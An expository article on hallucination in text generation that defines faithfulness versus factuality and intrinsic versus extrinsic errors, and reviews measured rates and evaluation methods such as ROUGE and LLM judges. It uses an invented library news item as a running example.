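# Hallucination and Unfaithfulness in Generated Text: Definitions and Measured Rates

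## Why generated text can say what its source does not

In research on text generation, a hallucination is a passage that is false or that is not supported by its source, meaning the document or documents the text should be based on. Researchers disagree about which of these faults the word should cover. A summary of a news article can contain a true fact that appears nowhere in the article, and an answer can follow its source exactly and still be wrong because the source was wrong. Text is called faithful if its source supports everything in it, even if some of it is false, and factual if everything in it is true, whether or not the source mentions it. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the word "hallucination" came from computer vision, where it first had a favourable sense and covered such things as adding detail to low-resolution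 images.

An invented newspaper item of two sentences is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

> The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library. Mayor Ana Ruiz opposed the closure.

### Summaries and answers

An extractive summariser copies sentences from the source. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, describe the usual set-up as a labelling task in which the program marks each sentence 1 or 0 and the sentences marked 1 form the summary. For the library item, the summary could be the first sentence, the second, or both. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences, so it can combine the vote and the mayor's opposition in one.

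*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) observed that copying large chunks of a document guarantees a basic level of grammar and accuracy. Paraphrase, generalisation and the use of outside knowledge need the freedom to choose new words. However, *FEQA* (2020), which proposes testing summaries by asking questions about them, reported that factual errors become more frequent as a summary's sentences overlap less with the source, and that extractive summarisers are largely faithful because they copy.

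Question answering can be grounded or closed-book. In grounded answering, the model works from documents that someone supplies or a search retrieves, as when a user pastes in the library item and asks how the council voted. In closed-book answering, the model has no documents and relies on what it learned in training. A closed-book answer has no source to be faithful to, so only its factuality is in question. The term is easy to confuse with "closed-domain", which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) use in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* for tasks whose output should contain nothing beyond the supplied text, nearly the opposite of closed-book.

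### One word at a time

Modern abstractive summaries and both kinds of answer usually come from a language model. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Teaching material from Stanford University shows how this prediction can produce both answers and summaries. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the beginning of an answer, "Charles", the most likely next word is "Darwin". To get a summary, the user supplies an article followed by "tl;dr" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"), and the model continues from there.

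Generation is a loop of two steps, which lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) set out: compute the probabilities for the next word from the prompt and everything generated so far, then draw one word from them. The new word joins the text and the loop runs again. For a source D and a summary S made of the words w₁ to w_T, the probability of the whole summary is the product of the probabilities at each step:

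$$P(S \mid D) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid D, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model summarising the library item has written "Mayor Ana Ruiz". For the next word, it might give "opposed" a probability of 0.70, "criticised" 0.15 and "backed" 0.05, with the rest spread over thousands of other words. A program that always takes the most likely word will write "opposed". A program that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will write "backed" one time in twenty. It will then continue fluently with "the closure", because it chooses each later word to follow the words already written. Ji and colleagues cite evidence that a common form of random drawing, which makes output more varied, is also associated with more hallucination. Always taking the most likely word does not eliminate hallucination, because that word can also be wrong.

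The source affects this loop only by shifting the probabilities. Nothing in the loop compares the finished sentence with the source or confines the model to words or facts that the source contains. In an example from See and colleagues, an article reported that Nigeria's new president, Muhammadu Buhari, was confident that his government could thwart criminals and others contributing to the country's instability. Their baseline model wrote that the government was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy". They then built a model that could also copy words directly from the article, and it wrote that Buhari plans to "aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". See and colleagues describe that output as accurate, but it combines two separate statements, because the article describes the corruption as national and places the violence in the northeast. So copying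 words doesn't guarantee faithfulness the way copying whole sentences mostly does.

The other cause is knowledge the model stored during training. A model trained on a great deal of text keeps some of its content in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge, along with the source, affects which words the model is likely to generate. Ji and colleagues cite research in which large models favoured stored knowledge over the text they were given.

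### What training on reference summaries rewards

The probabilities come from training. For abstractive summarisers, the standard method long relied on pairs of documents and reference summaries, the latter being summaries that people wrote. At each position the training procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to the word in the reference, and computes a penalty, the loss. See and colleagues write it as

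$$\text{loss}_t = -\log P(w_t^*)$$

where w*ₜ is the reference's word at position t. Averaging over all positions gives the loss for the summary, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller.

That formula uses only the probability the model gives to the reference's word. For example, two models might predict the fourth word of the reference "Mayor Ana Ruiz opposed the closure". The first gives "opposed" 0.6, "criticised" 0.3 and "backed" 0.01. The second gives "opposed" 0.6, "criticised" 0.01 and "backed" 0.3. Both incur a loss of about 0.51 (using natural logarithms), although the first model's most likely mistake is a near-synonym and the second's is a falsehood about the mayor. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same complaint in general terms, that the objective does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing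 a different synonym.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) write more cautiously in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that such training "does not necessarily reward" faithfulness. They are right to be cautious, because over many examples a model that picks up from the source who opposed what will predict the references better than a model that guesses. If every reference were faithful to its document, training would reward faithfulness indirectly, since faithfulness would improve prediction.

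But many references are not faithful to their sources. XSum, a widely used dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, takes each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and the remaining text as the document. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) explain in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* that this shortcut is a way to automate the collection. The journalist had no reason to repeat everything in the opening sentence later in the article, so the reference can contain details that the document lacks. For one article on the race for London mayor, Maynez and colleagues found the year 2016 in the reference but nowhere in the rest of the article. The problem isn't limited to the BBC. Zhang and colleagues print a news article about the high-wire performer Nik Wallenda with a reference summary that gives the year of his great-grandfather's death and mentions a live television broadcast,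 neither of which is in the article as printed. WikiBio pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with the articles' first sentences, and Ji and colleagues report a count in which 62% of those sentences contain information missing from the box.

A model trained on references that contain information missing from their sources is penalized for failing to predict that information. If many references for articles about buildings end with "which opened in" and a year that the source doesn't give, the easiest pattern for the model to learn is to put a plausible year after that phrase.

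Training also differs from use. During training, the model receives the reference's previous word at each step, even if it predicted a different one, whereas in use it receives the word it has just generated. This kind of training therefore never exposes the model to the consequences of its own mistakes, and Ji and colleagues note that errors can accumulate as the text gets longer.

### From one dataset to general instructions

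Zhang and colleagues divide the history of automatic summarisation into four stages: statistical methods, neural networks trained on document–summary pairs, pretrained models adapted to one dataset ("fine-tuning"), and large language models. Before large language models, an abstractive summariser typically specialised in one dataset, and its output took on the length and style, and sometimes the faults, of that dataset's reference summaries.

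Large language models start from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of web pages, books and other text. The penalty works as before, except that the model's prediction is compared with the word that actually came next instead of a word in a reference summary. Course notes from Calvin University stress that nobody has to label anything, because the right answer is already in the text. The lack of labels is also a weakness. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that no statement in the training text is marked "true" or "false", so the model learns from fluent examples alone.

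Continuing a web page is also different from doing what a user asks. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI closed much of that gap for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. First, they trained the model on examples of good responses written by people. Second, people ranked responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings. Third, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Stiennon and colleagues had already applied the same idea to summaries of Reddit posts. Their labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on such feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate references.

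Training on preferences between whole summaries can penalise an invented fact more than an unusual synonym, which the word-by-word loss can't do by itself. This works only to the extent that the people comparing the summaries notice the invention and mind it, and Stiennon's researchers agreed with one another on just 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that models trained this way invented material about half as often as GPT-3 on closed-domain tasks. General models that follow instructions have since become the usual way to get a summary, with no summarisation dataset needed, but they still generate text through the same loop.

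The change also made ROUGE, the field's main family of automatic scores, a less reliable measure of summary quality. Goyal and colleagues showed participants three systems' summaries of recent CNN and BBC articles, and the participants strongly preferred those by an instruction-following GPT-3. Yet on standard datasets, GPT-3's summaries scored about seven points lower on ROUGE-L than those of the best specialised models.

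### ROUGE: counting shared words

ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004) because even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the field's annual competition would have taken more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the tested summary, and ROUGE-2 is the same share for pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Later work usually combines these shares with the corresponding shares of the tested summary, as *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) describes, but the simpler version is enough to show the difficulty.

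Suppose the reference is "Mayor Ana Ruiz opposed the closure of the Elm Street library", which has eleven words and ten adjacent pairs. Changing "Ruiz" to "Lopez" leaves ten of the eleven words matching, so ROUGE-1 is 10/11, or 0.91. It also changes two pairs, "Ana Ruiz" and "Ruiz opposed", so ROUGE-2 is 8/10, or 0.80.

| Summary under test | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor Ana Lopez opposed the closure of the Elm Street library | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
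| Mayor Ana Ruiz backed the closure of the Elm Street library | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Ana Ruiz, the mayor, was against shutting the library on Elm Street | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The versions with the wrong name and the reversed opinion both score much higher on ROUGE-2 than the accurate paraphrase. Lin's own paper gives a similar example. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, though ROUGE-L ranks the correct one higher.

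The same happens in real summaries. For the article about the London mayoral race, in which Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination, one system in Maynez and colleagues' study wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor. No such person appears in the article. The summary's ROUGE-1 score was 45.7 out of 100, above the 38.4 average of the study's best system. Across the whole sample, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only about 0.2 with human judgements of faithfulness, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which a teacher tackled a student who had opened fire at a school. The generated summary named the teacher as the one who opened fire.

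Lin designed ROUGE to estimate how much of a human summary's content a machine summary covers, not to check facts, and he tested it against human scores for coverage. Researchers still use it to evaluate general-purpose models. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) scored prompted models with ROUGE and with BERTScore, which compares words by learned representations of their meaning, and found that summaries close in meaning to the references were not always close in wording.

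### Four summaries of the library item

If word overlap cannot pick out the faulty summaries, someone has to decide what counts as a fault. Suppose that the Elm Street library opened in 1931, which the newspaper item does not mention, and that four programs summarise the item as follows:

- By 7 votes to 4, the council decided on Tuesday to shut the Elm Street library, over the objections of Mayor Ana Ruiz.
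- The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library, a decision that Mayor Ana Ruiz backed.
- The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library, which opened in 1931.
- The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library, which opened in 1958.

The faithful paraphrase shares few phrases with the newspaper item but keeps its meaning. The summary that says Ruiz backed the closure misrepresents the source, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. Adding a year that the source doesn't contain is an extrinsic hallucination, even if the year is correct. Someone with only the newspaper item can't tell the true year from the false one. A local historian could, and might be glad of the true year, but a clerk who needs a record of what the newspaper printed would want neither. Whether the summary with the true year is faulty may therefore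 depend on what it is used for.

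## The view that any unsupported statement is a hallucination

On one view, a summary contains a hallucination if it has a span, meaning a run of one or more words, that the source document does not support, regardless of how the summary will be used. Maynez and colleagues gave this view its usual form in 2020. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations. The year 1931 does, because the newspaper item does not contain it, even if the library did open that year. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses much the same definition for summaries, answers to questions and text based on retrieved documents.

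### The definition and two ways to divide it

Call the source document D and the summary S, and split S into its separate claims. Then

$$S \text{ is faithful to } D \iff D \models c \ \text{ for every claim } c \text{ in } S$$

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment: someone who read D would conclude that c is true. One failed claim makes the whole summary unfaithful.

Maynez and colleagues sort hallucinations by where their material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination takes terms from the document and misrepresents them. In summaries of the article about the London mayoral race, one system described the new Conservative nominee, Zac Goldsmith, as a "former London mayoral candidate", and another described his Labour rival as "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". An extrinsic hallucination adds something that isn't in the document, such as the first name "Nigel" for Goldsmith, or the year 2016,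 which counts even though it was correct. Maynez and colleagues suspect that intrinsic errors come from a model that represents the document poorly, and extrinsic ones from a model that continues text much as it would with no document at all.

Ji and colleagues define hallucination more broadly, as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They also separate intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations by their logical relation to the source instead of by where the content came from. A hallucination is intrinsic if the source contradicts it (D ⊨ ¬c) and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In their example of an intrinsic hallucination, the source dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. The two methods agree on most cases but not all. Maynez and colleagues class "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as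 intrinsic because the article does not confirm it, but under Ji's definition it is extrinsic unless the article also contradicts it.

"Extrinsic" has since acquired another meaning. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for large language models, defines extrinsic hallucinations relative to the model's training data rather than the document it was given. A correct opening year that the model had learned in training would be extrinsic in the older sense but presumably not a hallucination in the newer one.

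### "According to the source"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test of whether a document supports a sentence that people can apply without training in logic, called "attributable to identified sources". A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

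A statement has to make sense without the source before anyone judges whether the source supports it. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the program answers "he was 25 years old", the hearer tests the full claim that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. Rashkin and colleagues therefore first asked annotators whether they could understand the output without seeing the source. The annotators then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information. The order mattered because people who already have the source tend to fill the gaps in a vague sentence.

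The standard is strict enough that one answer in the instructions fails for giving the opening of the New York subway as "late 1904" when the document gives only 1904. Annotators judged each output as a whole rather than phrase by phrase, because two phrases that the source supports separately can mean something different when a program joins them.

### Reasons for the strict view

People read a summary to learn what a document contains without reading the document itself, so anything added from elsewhere misinforms them about the document. Rashkin and colleagues judge this by whether the source would agree with the interpretation, a journalistic standard they borrow from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network.

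Unsupported statements are also harder to check. A reader who doubts that the council voted 7 to 4 can find the sentence in the item, but one who doubts the year 1931 has to look elsewhere, with no indication of where. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), annotators needed only the document when it directly supported a summary sentence. Otherwise they had to search the web, and to accept the sentence on outside evidence they had to cite a reliable page. Ji and colleagues write that the field is cautious about extrinsic hallucinations because nobody can verify them from the source, which makes them riskier.

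The judge also doesn't have to decide what is true about the world, so two people who disagree about politics or medicine can in principle agree about what an article says. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a similar distinction between factuality, which requires an outside authority on what is true, and hallucination, which is a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use.

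A true addition can also do harm. Ji and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model reproduces a real person's email address or phone number from its training data, because the source does not contain it. A definition that exempted true statements would not cover this case. The view also had practical support, at least in 2020, when Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong. That support weakens as models improve, but the other arguments don't depend on how often additions are false.

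Only the paraphrase is acceptable among the four summaries of the library item. The summaries with 1931 and 1958 both fail because the source supports neither year, even though 1931 is correct. Maynez and colleagues also define hallucination strictly, but they would not reject the summary with 1931 because they accept some hallucinations that are true. The strict view treats every hallucination as a fault.

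### How much may a reader infer?

The exemption for inference can be hard to apply. "The council cast eleven votes" appears nowhere in the library item, but seven plus four is eleven, so nobody would call it invented. Rashkin and colleagues give a harder example. A source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the statement to be judged is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition is correct, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions.

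Ding and colleagues found a similar case in a real summary. The document said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and the summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers will recognize this as a paraphrase only if they know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, and otherwise the claim will seem unsupported.

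A natural repair is to let the judge use background knowledge, E, alongside the document, D, so that a claim passes if D and E together entail it. With no limit on E, this abandons the view, because any true statement passes. The opening year of the Elm Street library is a fact about the world, so E contains it and "opened in 1931" passes. If the source is accurate, faithfulness then becomes the same as truth. Defenders therefore need to distinguish knowledge that helps a reader understand what the document says from knowledge that adds to it, and the green jacket is very close to the boundary.

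Ding and colleagues leave such cases unsettled and put them in a separate class, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that the document entails only when combined with outside knowledge. They count knowledge of the language as part of the document. Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from language models' summaries of short passages. On average, about 9% of a model's sentences were Out-Dependent, which is enough for such cases to matter.

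Vague words make the source-based definition hard to apply even when no outside facts are involved. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, asks whether a temperature above 22 °C entails "It's a warm day". He also points out that a forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" would fail a literal test because the weather data mention no walls, and that some additions are highly probable, though not certain, given the source. Defenders can answer that Rashkin's test allows for this with a "chosen level of confidence", which can be higher for medical notes than for restaurant listings. Rashkin and colleagues say that users of the test must decide where to draw the line. That is a fair answer, but two studies can then both apply the source-based definition and still count different things as hallucinations.

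### "President Obama"

Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and, separately, the office of the President of the United States, without stating that Obama holds it. A journalist who knows the story writes "President Obama". Hardly any reader would object to the phrase, but Maynez and colleagues count it as an intrinsic hallucination because both pieces come from the document and only the link between them is new.

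The argument for the rule is that it has to cover cases where the added title is wrong. Who is president depends on the date, and a language model's stored knowledge may be older or newer than the article. If the model gives the title to someone who has left office, a reader can't use the document to distinguish that error from the journalist's harmless addition.

Names raise the same problem. In one of Rashkin's examples, a program stated that Ann Veneman had received an award, while the document referred only to "veneman" and "she". Three of five annotators ruled that the document did not support the answer. They applied the rule correctly, since a surname does not identify a person, but anyone who had followed the conversation would have known who it was. The rule is a poor guide to how much an unsupported statement matters. Defenders of the view can accept that and grade hallucinations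 by severity, as Reiter (2025) recommends in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*. For example, falsely reporting that a patient was vomiting is much worse than falsely reporting that the patient's wife was.

### When the source is wrong

Suppose the newspaper made a mistake and the council voted 8 to 3. On this view, a summary that repeats "7 to 4" is faithful but false, while one that corrects the figure without comment is a hallucination. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) accept this consequence in *FaithBench*, giving the example that "water is odorless" is a hallucination if the passage states that water has a smell.

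A summary that repeats a source's error can reasonably be called faithful. "According to the newspaper, the council voted 7 to 4" remains true even if the newspaper got the vote wrong, and whether the newspaper can be trusted is a separate question. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to ignore whether the source was correct, and they call attribution a necessary but not sufficient step towards good text. But summaries usually leave out "according to", and someone who reads only "The council voted 7 to 4" will take it as a fact about the council. A program that notices the mistake would serve that reader best by reporting the printed figure and flagging the doubt, but the source does not support the added flag.

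*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that before calling anything a hallucination, one should specify the world the text is supposed to describe, the inputs the model could see, and a policy for conflicts between them. In these terms, the strict view is one possible policy, under which the document takes precedence. That seems right for a summary, but much less obviously so for an answer to "How did the council vote?"

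A source that contradicts itself is a worse problem for the formal version. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every claim. If an article gives the vote as 7 to 4 in one paragraph and 8 to 3 in another, any summary of it would therefore be faithful. Human judges don't reason that way, but it is unclear what they should do instead. Researchers have mostly avoided the question. Van Deemter assumes a consistent input, and both Bao's and Ding's teams removed inconsistent passages from their data.

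### What a faithful summary can leave out

A summary can also fail by leaving something out. Van Deemter holds that a text should give "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth", and the faithfulness test covers only the last part, with the source in place of the truth. He notes that Ji and colleagues do not discuss omission when they define hallucination for programs that turn data into text. His main complaint, though, is that existing classifications of errors disagree with one another and that each groups together different kinds of misinformation.

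His remedy is to test entailment in both directions and to mark contradictions separately. Suppose the input data describe x as an Italian restaurant with low prices:

| Output | Follows from the input? | Input follows from it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is an affordable Italian restaurant | yes | yes | well matched |
| x is an Italian restaurant | yes | no | too weak |
| x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant | no | yes | too strong |
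| x is a veggie restaurant | no | no | independent |
| x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant | no | no | contradictory |

Ji's scheme has no label for output that is too weak. It labels both "affordable veggie Italian" and "veggie" extrinsic, although the second also omits the cuisine and the price. Van Deemter admits that his own scheme is coarse. It does not measure how much is missing, and it puts "The cat is on the mat" in the same category as "x is a veggie restaurant".

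The second direction cannot apply to summaries unchanged, because a summary that entailed its whole source would leave nothing out. But without it, faithfulness is too easy to achieve. Maynez and colleagues point out that the first sentence of an article is always faithful to the article. An empty summary is also faithful by the formula above, because it contains no claims that could be unsupported.

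Some omissions also mislead. Suppose the library item had a third sentence saying that the library would reopen next door in the spring. The sentence "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library" would still pass, but its readers would believe the neighbourhood was losing its library. Van Deemter's example is a weather forecast that does not mention a hurricane. Reiter quotes a basketball report that says Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would call a statement a hallucination if it leads the reader to a false belief, even if it is literally true.

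In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn that idea into a test for news previews, each made up of a headline and a picture. They compare what a reader would conclude from the preview with what the same reader would conclude from the full article, and call the preview misleading if the perceived nature or implications of the event differ substantially. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article focuses on public concern that aggressive operations were hurting ordinary immigrants.

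Defenders have two replies. The first is to widen the test. Rashkin's instructions already require annotators to reject output that is misleadingly worded or lacks important context, and van Deemter argues that any test should consider what a sentence implies as well as what it states. A wider test handles the library and basketball cases. But the judge must then predict what readers will assume, and a large part of the definition's appeal was that anyone could check the verdict against the document.

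The other reply is to call omission a separate fault and measure it separately. A good practical reason to do so, given in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), is that an omitted fact leaves no span in the output to verify. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on AI-written clinical notes. They gave LLM judges pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, at marking down the note with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the error was a missing fact. Three human audits had found that omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in such notes.

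Detection improved when Fox and colleagues reversed the procedure, listing the facts established in the consultation and checking the note for each one. This is van Deemter's second direction, limited to the facts that matter. The more sensitive of their two methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Someone also has to decide which facts matter. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details, they agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, another pair reached 0.66.

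## The view that true additions are acceptable

On the rival view, an addition is a fault only if it is false, so a summary may add the library's true opening year. Maynez and colleagues hold this view, although the strict view relies on their definition of hallucination. They accept hallucinations that "lead to better summaries", provided the result is factual given the document and its associated background knowledge.

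They reason that a person who writes a summary knows things that the document leaves out, so some of that knowledge naturally gets in. A sports report is better if its writer understands the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to allow for what that audience doesn't know. Maynez and colleagues added that the field had no consensus on whether to tolerate such additions, and it still has none. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs an LLM judge to fail any sentence with information absent from the source and any doubtful sentence, while other work from the same year argues that this kind of checking is unfair.

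### The document plus background knowledge

A factual hallucination is information in a summary that is correct but does not come from the document. Let K be the background knowledge that a judge may use. The looser test is

$$S \text{ is acceptable} \iff D \cup K \models c \ \text{ for every claim } c \text{ in } S$$

A claim c is a factual hallucination if it passes the test only with K. If K is empty, the test is the same as the strict one. An unlimited K would defeat the purpose of the strict view, but it is acceptable here because holders of the looser view want every true claim to pass.

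The looser test can change the verdict on only one of the four summaries of the library item, the one with 1931. That summary passes if K includes the history of the Elm Street library, but fails if K is limited to what most adults know. Under either test, the paraphrase passes and the summary saying Ruiz "backed" the closure fails, because the item contradicts it. The summary with 1958 also fails, because that date is false.

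The view that true additions are acceptable leaves out one of Maynez and colleagues' two conditions, that the addition should improve the summary. For example, "Mayor Ana Ruiz, a human being, opposed the closure" contains a true addition that doesn't help the reader. Bao and colleagues keep this condition in their category of "benign" hallucinations, which must be supported by world knowledge, common sense or reasoning and must also be acceptable or welcome to a reader.

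The formula also assumes that the document and the background knowledge agree. If the newspaper printed 7 to 4 and the council's minutes give 8 to 3, the looser test has the same problem as the strict test has with a source that contradicts itself. Ding and colleagues assume that no such conflict arises. Maynez and colleagues treated a summary that contradicts its document as not factual, so a summariser may add to the newspaper's account but may not silently correct it.

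### How many additions are true?

The exemption would matter little if nearly all additions were false, as Maynez and colleagues found in 2020. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, got a different result by examining individual names, places, dates and numbers ("entities"). They used BART, a pretrained summariser, to summarise 800 articles from XsUM, the BBC dataset, and extracted 2,838 entities from the summaries. Two of the researchers and three graduate students first checked whether the article supported each entity. If it didn't, they searched sources such as Wikipedia and Google, and if they found nothing either way they counted the entity as false.

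| Label | Entities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% | "Edinburgh Zoo", which the article names |
| True addition | 441 | 15.5% | "Cardiff", for a chameleon that the article says was in Marl Park |
| False or unverifiable addition | 421 | 14.8% | "Waverley", as the name of the cafe in the Sydney siege |
| Misused material from the article | 55 | 1.9% | "Swansea", a victim's home town, as the site of a power station |

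Slightly more than half of the added entities (441 of 862) were true. This contradicts the earlier finding less directly than it seems to. Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries, so one wrong name made a summary false even if its other details were true. The two studies also used different summarisers.

Some true additions are useful. One article refers to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary introduces him as "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". A reader who doesn't follow European politics needs that information, but a strict judge would mark both the title and the first name as hallucinations.

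### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

Cao and colleagues then looked for a way to separate true additions from false ones automatically. They blank out an entity e in the summary, leaving the surrounding words c, and compute two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = P(e \mid c) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{posterior}}(e) = P(e \mid c, D)$$

One language model estimates an entity's prior probability from the rest of the summary alone. Another, trained to fill in blanked-out entities with the article in view, estimates the posterior probability. The assumption is that reading the article should not make a wrong entity much more likely.

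An article can raise the probability of a word it does not contain, because it may contain clues to that word. From the sentence alone, the blank in "a chameleon that was found in a ___ park" could be almost any city. But the article mentions Marl Park and RSPCA Cymru, the Welsh branch of an animal charity, and a model trained on enough Welsh news can infer Cardiff from these. The average posterior was 0.763 for entities that the article supported, 0.599 for true additions and 0.133 for false ones.

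To classify a new entity, their program compares it with labelled entities on these two probabilities and on whether the entity appears in the article, then uses the labels of the 20 most similar ones. It separated true entities from false ones with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for a rule that rejects every entity missing from the article. Identifying additions and sorting them into true and false at the same time was harder. Only 61% of the entities that the program labelled as true additions were true additions, and it found 56% of the false additions.

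They also used the program in training, penalising the summariser for entities it classified as false. The share of entities classified as true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the share classified as true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. This suggests that training can reduce a summariser's false additions without reducing its true ones, although the same program was used for both the penalty and the scoring.

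The method's weakness is that a model's probabilities reflect its training text, which doesn't always match the truth. When Cao and colleagues trained the second model on a different collection of news, many true additions got very low posteriors, and they concluded that much of the knowledge had come from the XSum training articles. If the training articles never mentioned the Elm Street library, 1931 would look as suspicious as 1958.

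### What LLM judges do with true additions

Today a developer would more likely prompt a large language model to do the sorting. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested how well that works on 1,336 news summaries. They started with correct summaries and left about a third unchanged. They added a short description of something named in the summary to each of the others, either a correct one ("Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom") or a wrong one ("Belfast, a city in America"). The model had to say whether each summary was faithful to the article and whether it was factual.

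With a plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly labelled 95% of the summaries with false additions, 51% of those with no addition and 41% of those with true additions. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its accuracy on summaries with true additions to 22%. In one case, it described calling Scotland a "home nation of the United Kingdom" as true but irrelevant to the study in the article, but still labelled the summary faithful. Even when it could look up evidence in the article and in a knowledge base, it correctly labelled at most 48% of the summaries with true additions.

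How serious these errors are depends on the definition of hallucination. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of the step-by-step errors on true additions. In 19, GPT-4o had found no hallucination. These are missed hallucinations on the strict view but harmless on the looser one, which accepts true additions as well as faithful sentences. In another nine, GPT-4o had called the true addition false. That verdict is wrong on the looser view, and right for the wrong reason on the strict view.

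GPT-4o is an old model, and real summarisers seldom add facts so mechanically, but Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern with the newer GPT-5 on sentences that models had actually written. GPT-5 recognised few of the sentences that needed outside knowledge, and the judges they tested mostly mistook such sentences for faithful ones. An LLM judge told to apply the strict test may therefore be applying something closer to the looser one.

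### Writers who add context on purpose

The newest argument for the looser view comes from Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026). In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, they object to several studies that reported fewer hallucinations in summaries by large language models than in summaries by people. These studies, they argue, checked claims only against the source and so treated helpful explanations and inventions as the same fault. In their view, people mostly add material deliberately to give context, whereas models mostly fabricate it, so a source-only check penalises people for doing their job well. They would reserve "genuine hallucination" for claims that no credible source can verify.

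Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The choice of test changed whether people or models scored higher on only one of five datasets, in which people had summarised research papers for general readers. Those writers explain science with background facts that the papers leave unstated, and their scores recovered once the checkers could consult the web. On the other four datasets, people scored higher than the models even when checkers used only the source. The recovery shows that the additions were true, but it doesn't establish that the writers made them on purpose, though that is a reasonable inference.

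Liu and colleagues use "faithfulness" more loosely than usual in their human ratings, because their raters could consult outside references to confirm general knowledge. The ratings therefore partly measure what other researchers call factuality.

### When a true statement misleads about the document

The strict view's main objection, that additions misinform readers about the document, is strongest in law and medicine. Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of a lease, and the summary includes a right to 30 days' notice that comes from local law, not the lease. The right exists, but the tenant now believes the landlord agreed to it in writing. Similarly, if a summary of a consultation mentions a penicillin allergy that the model took from an older record, the next doctor will assume someone asked about allergies that day.

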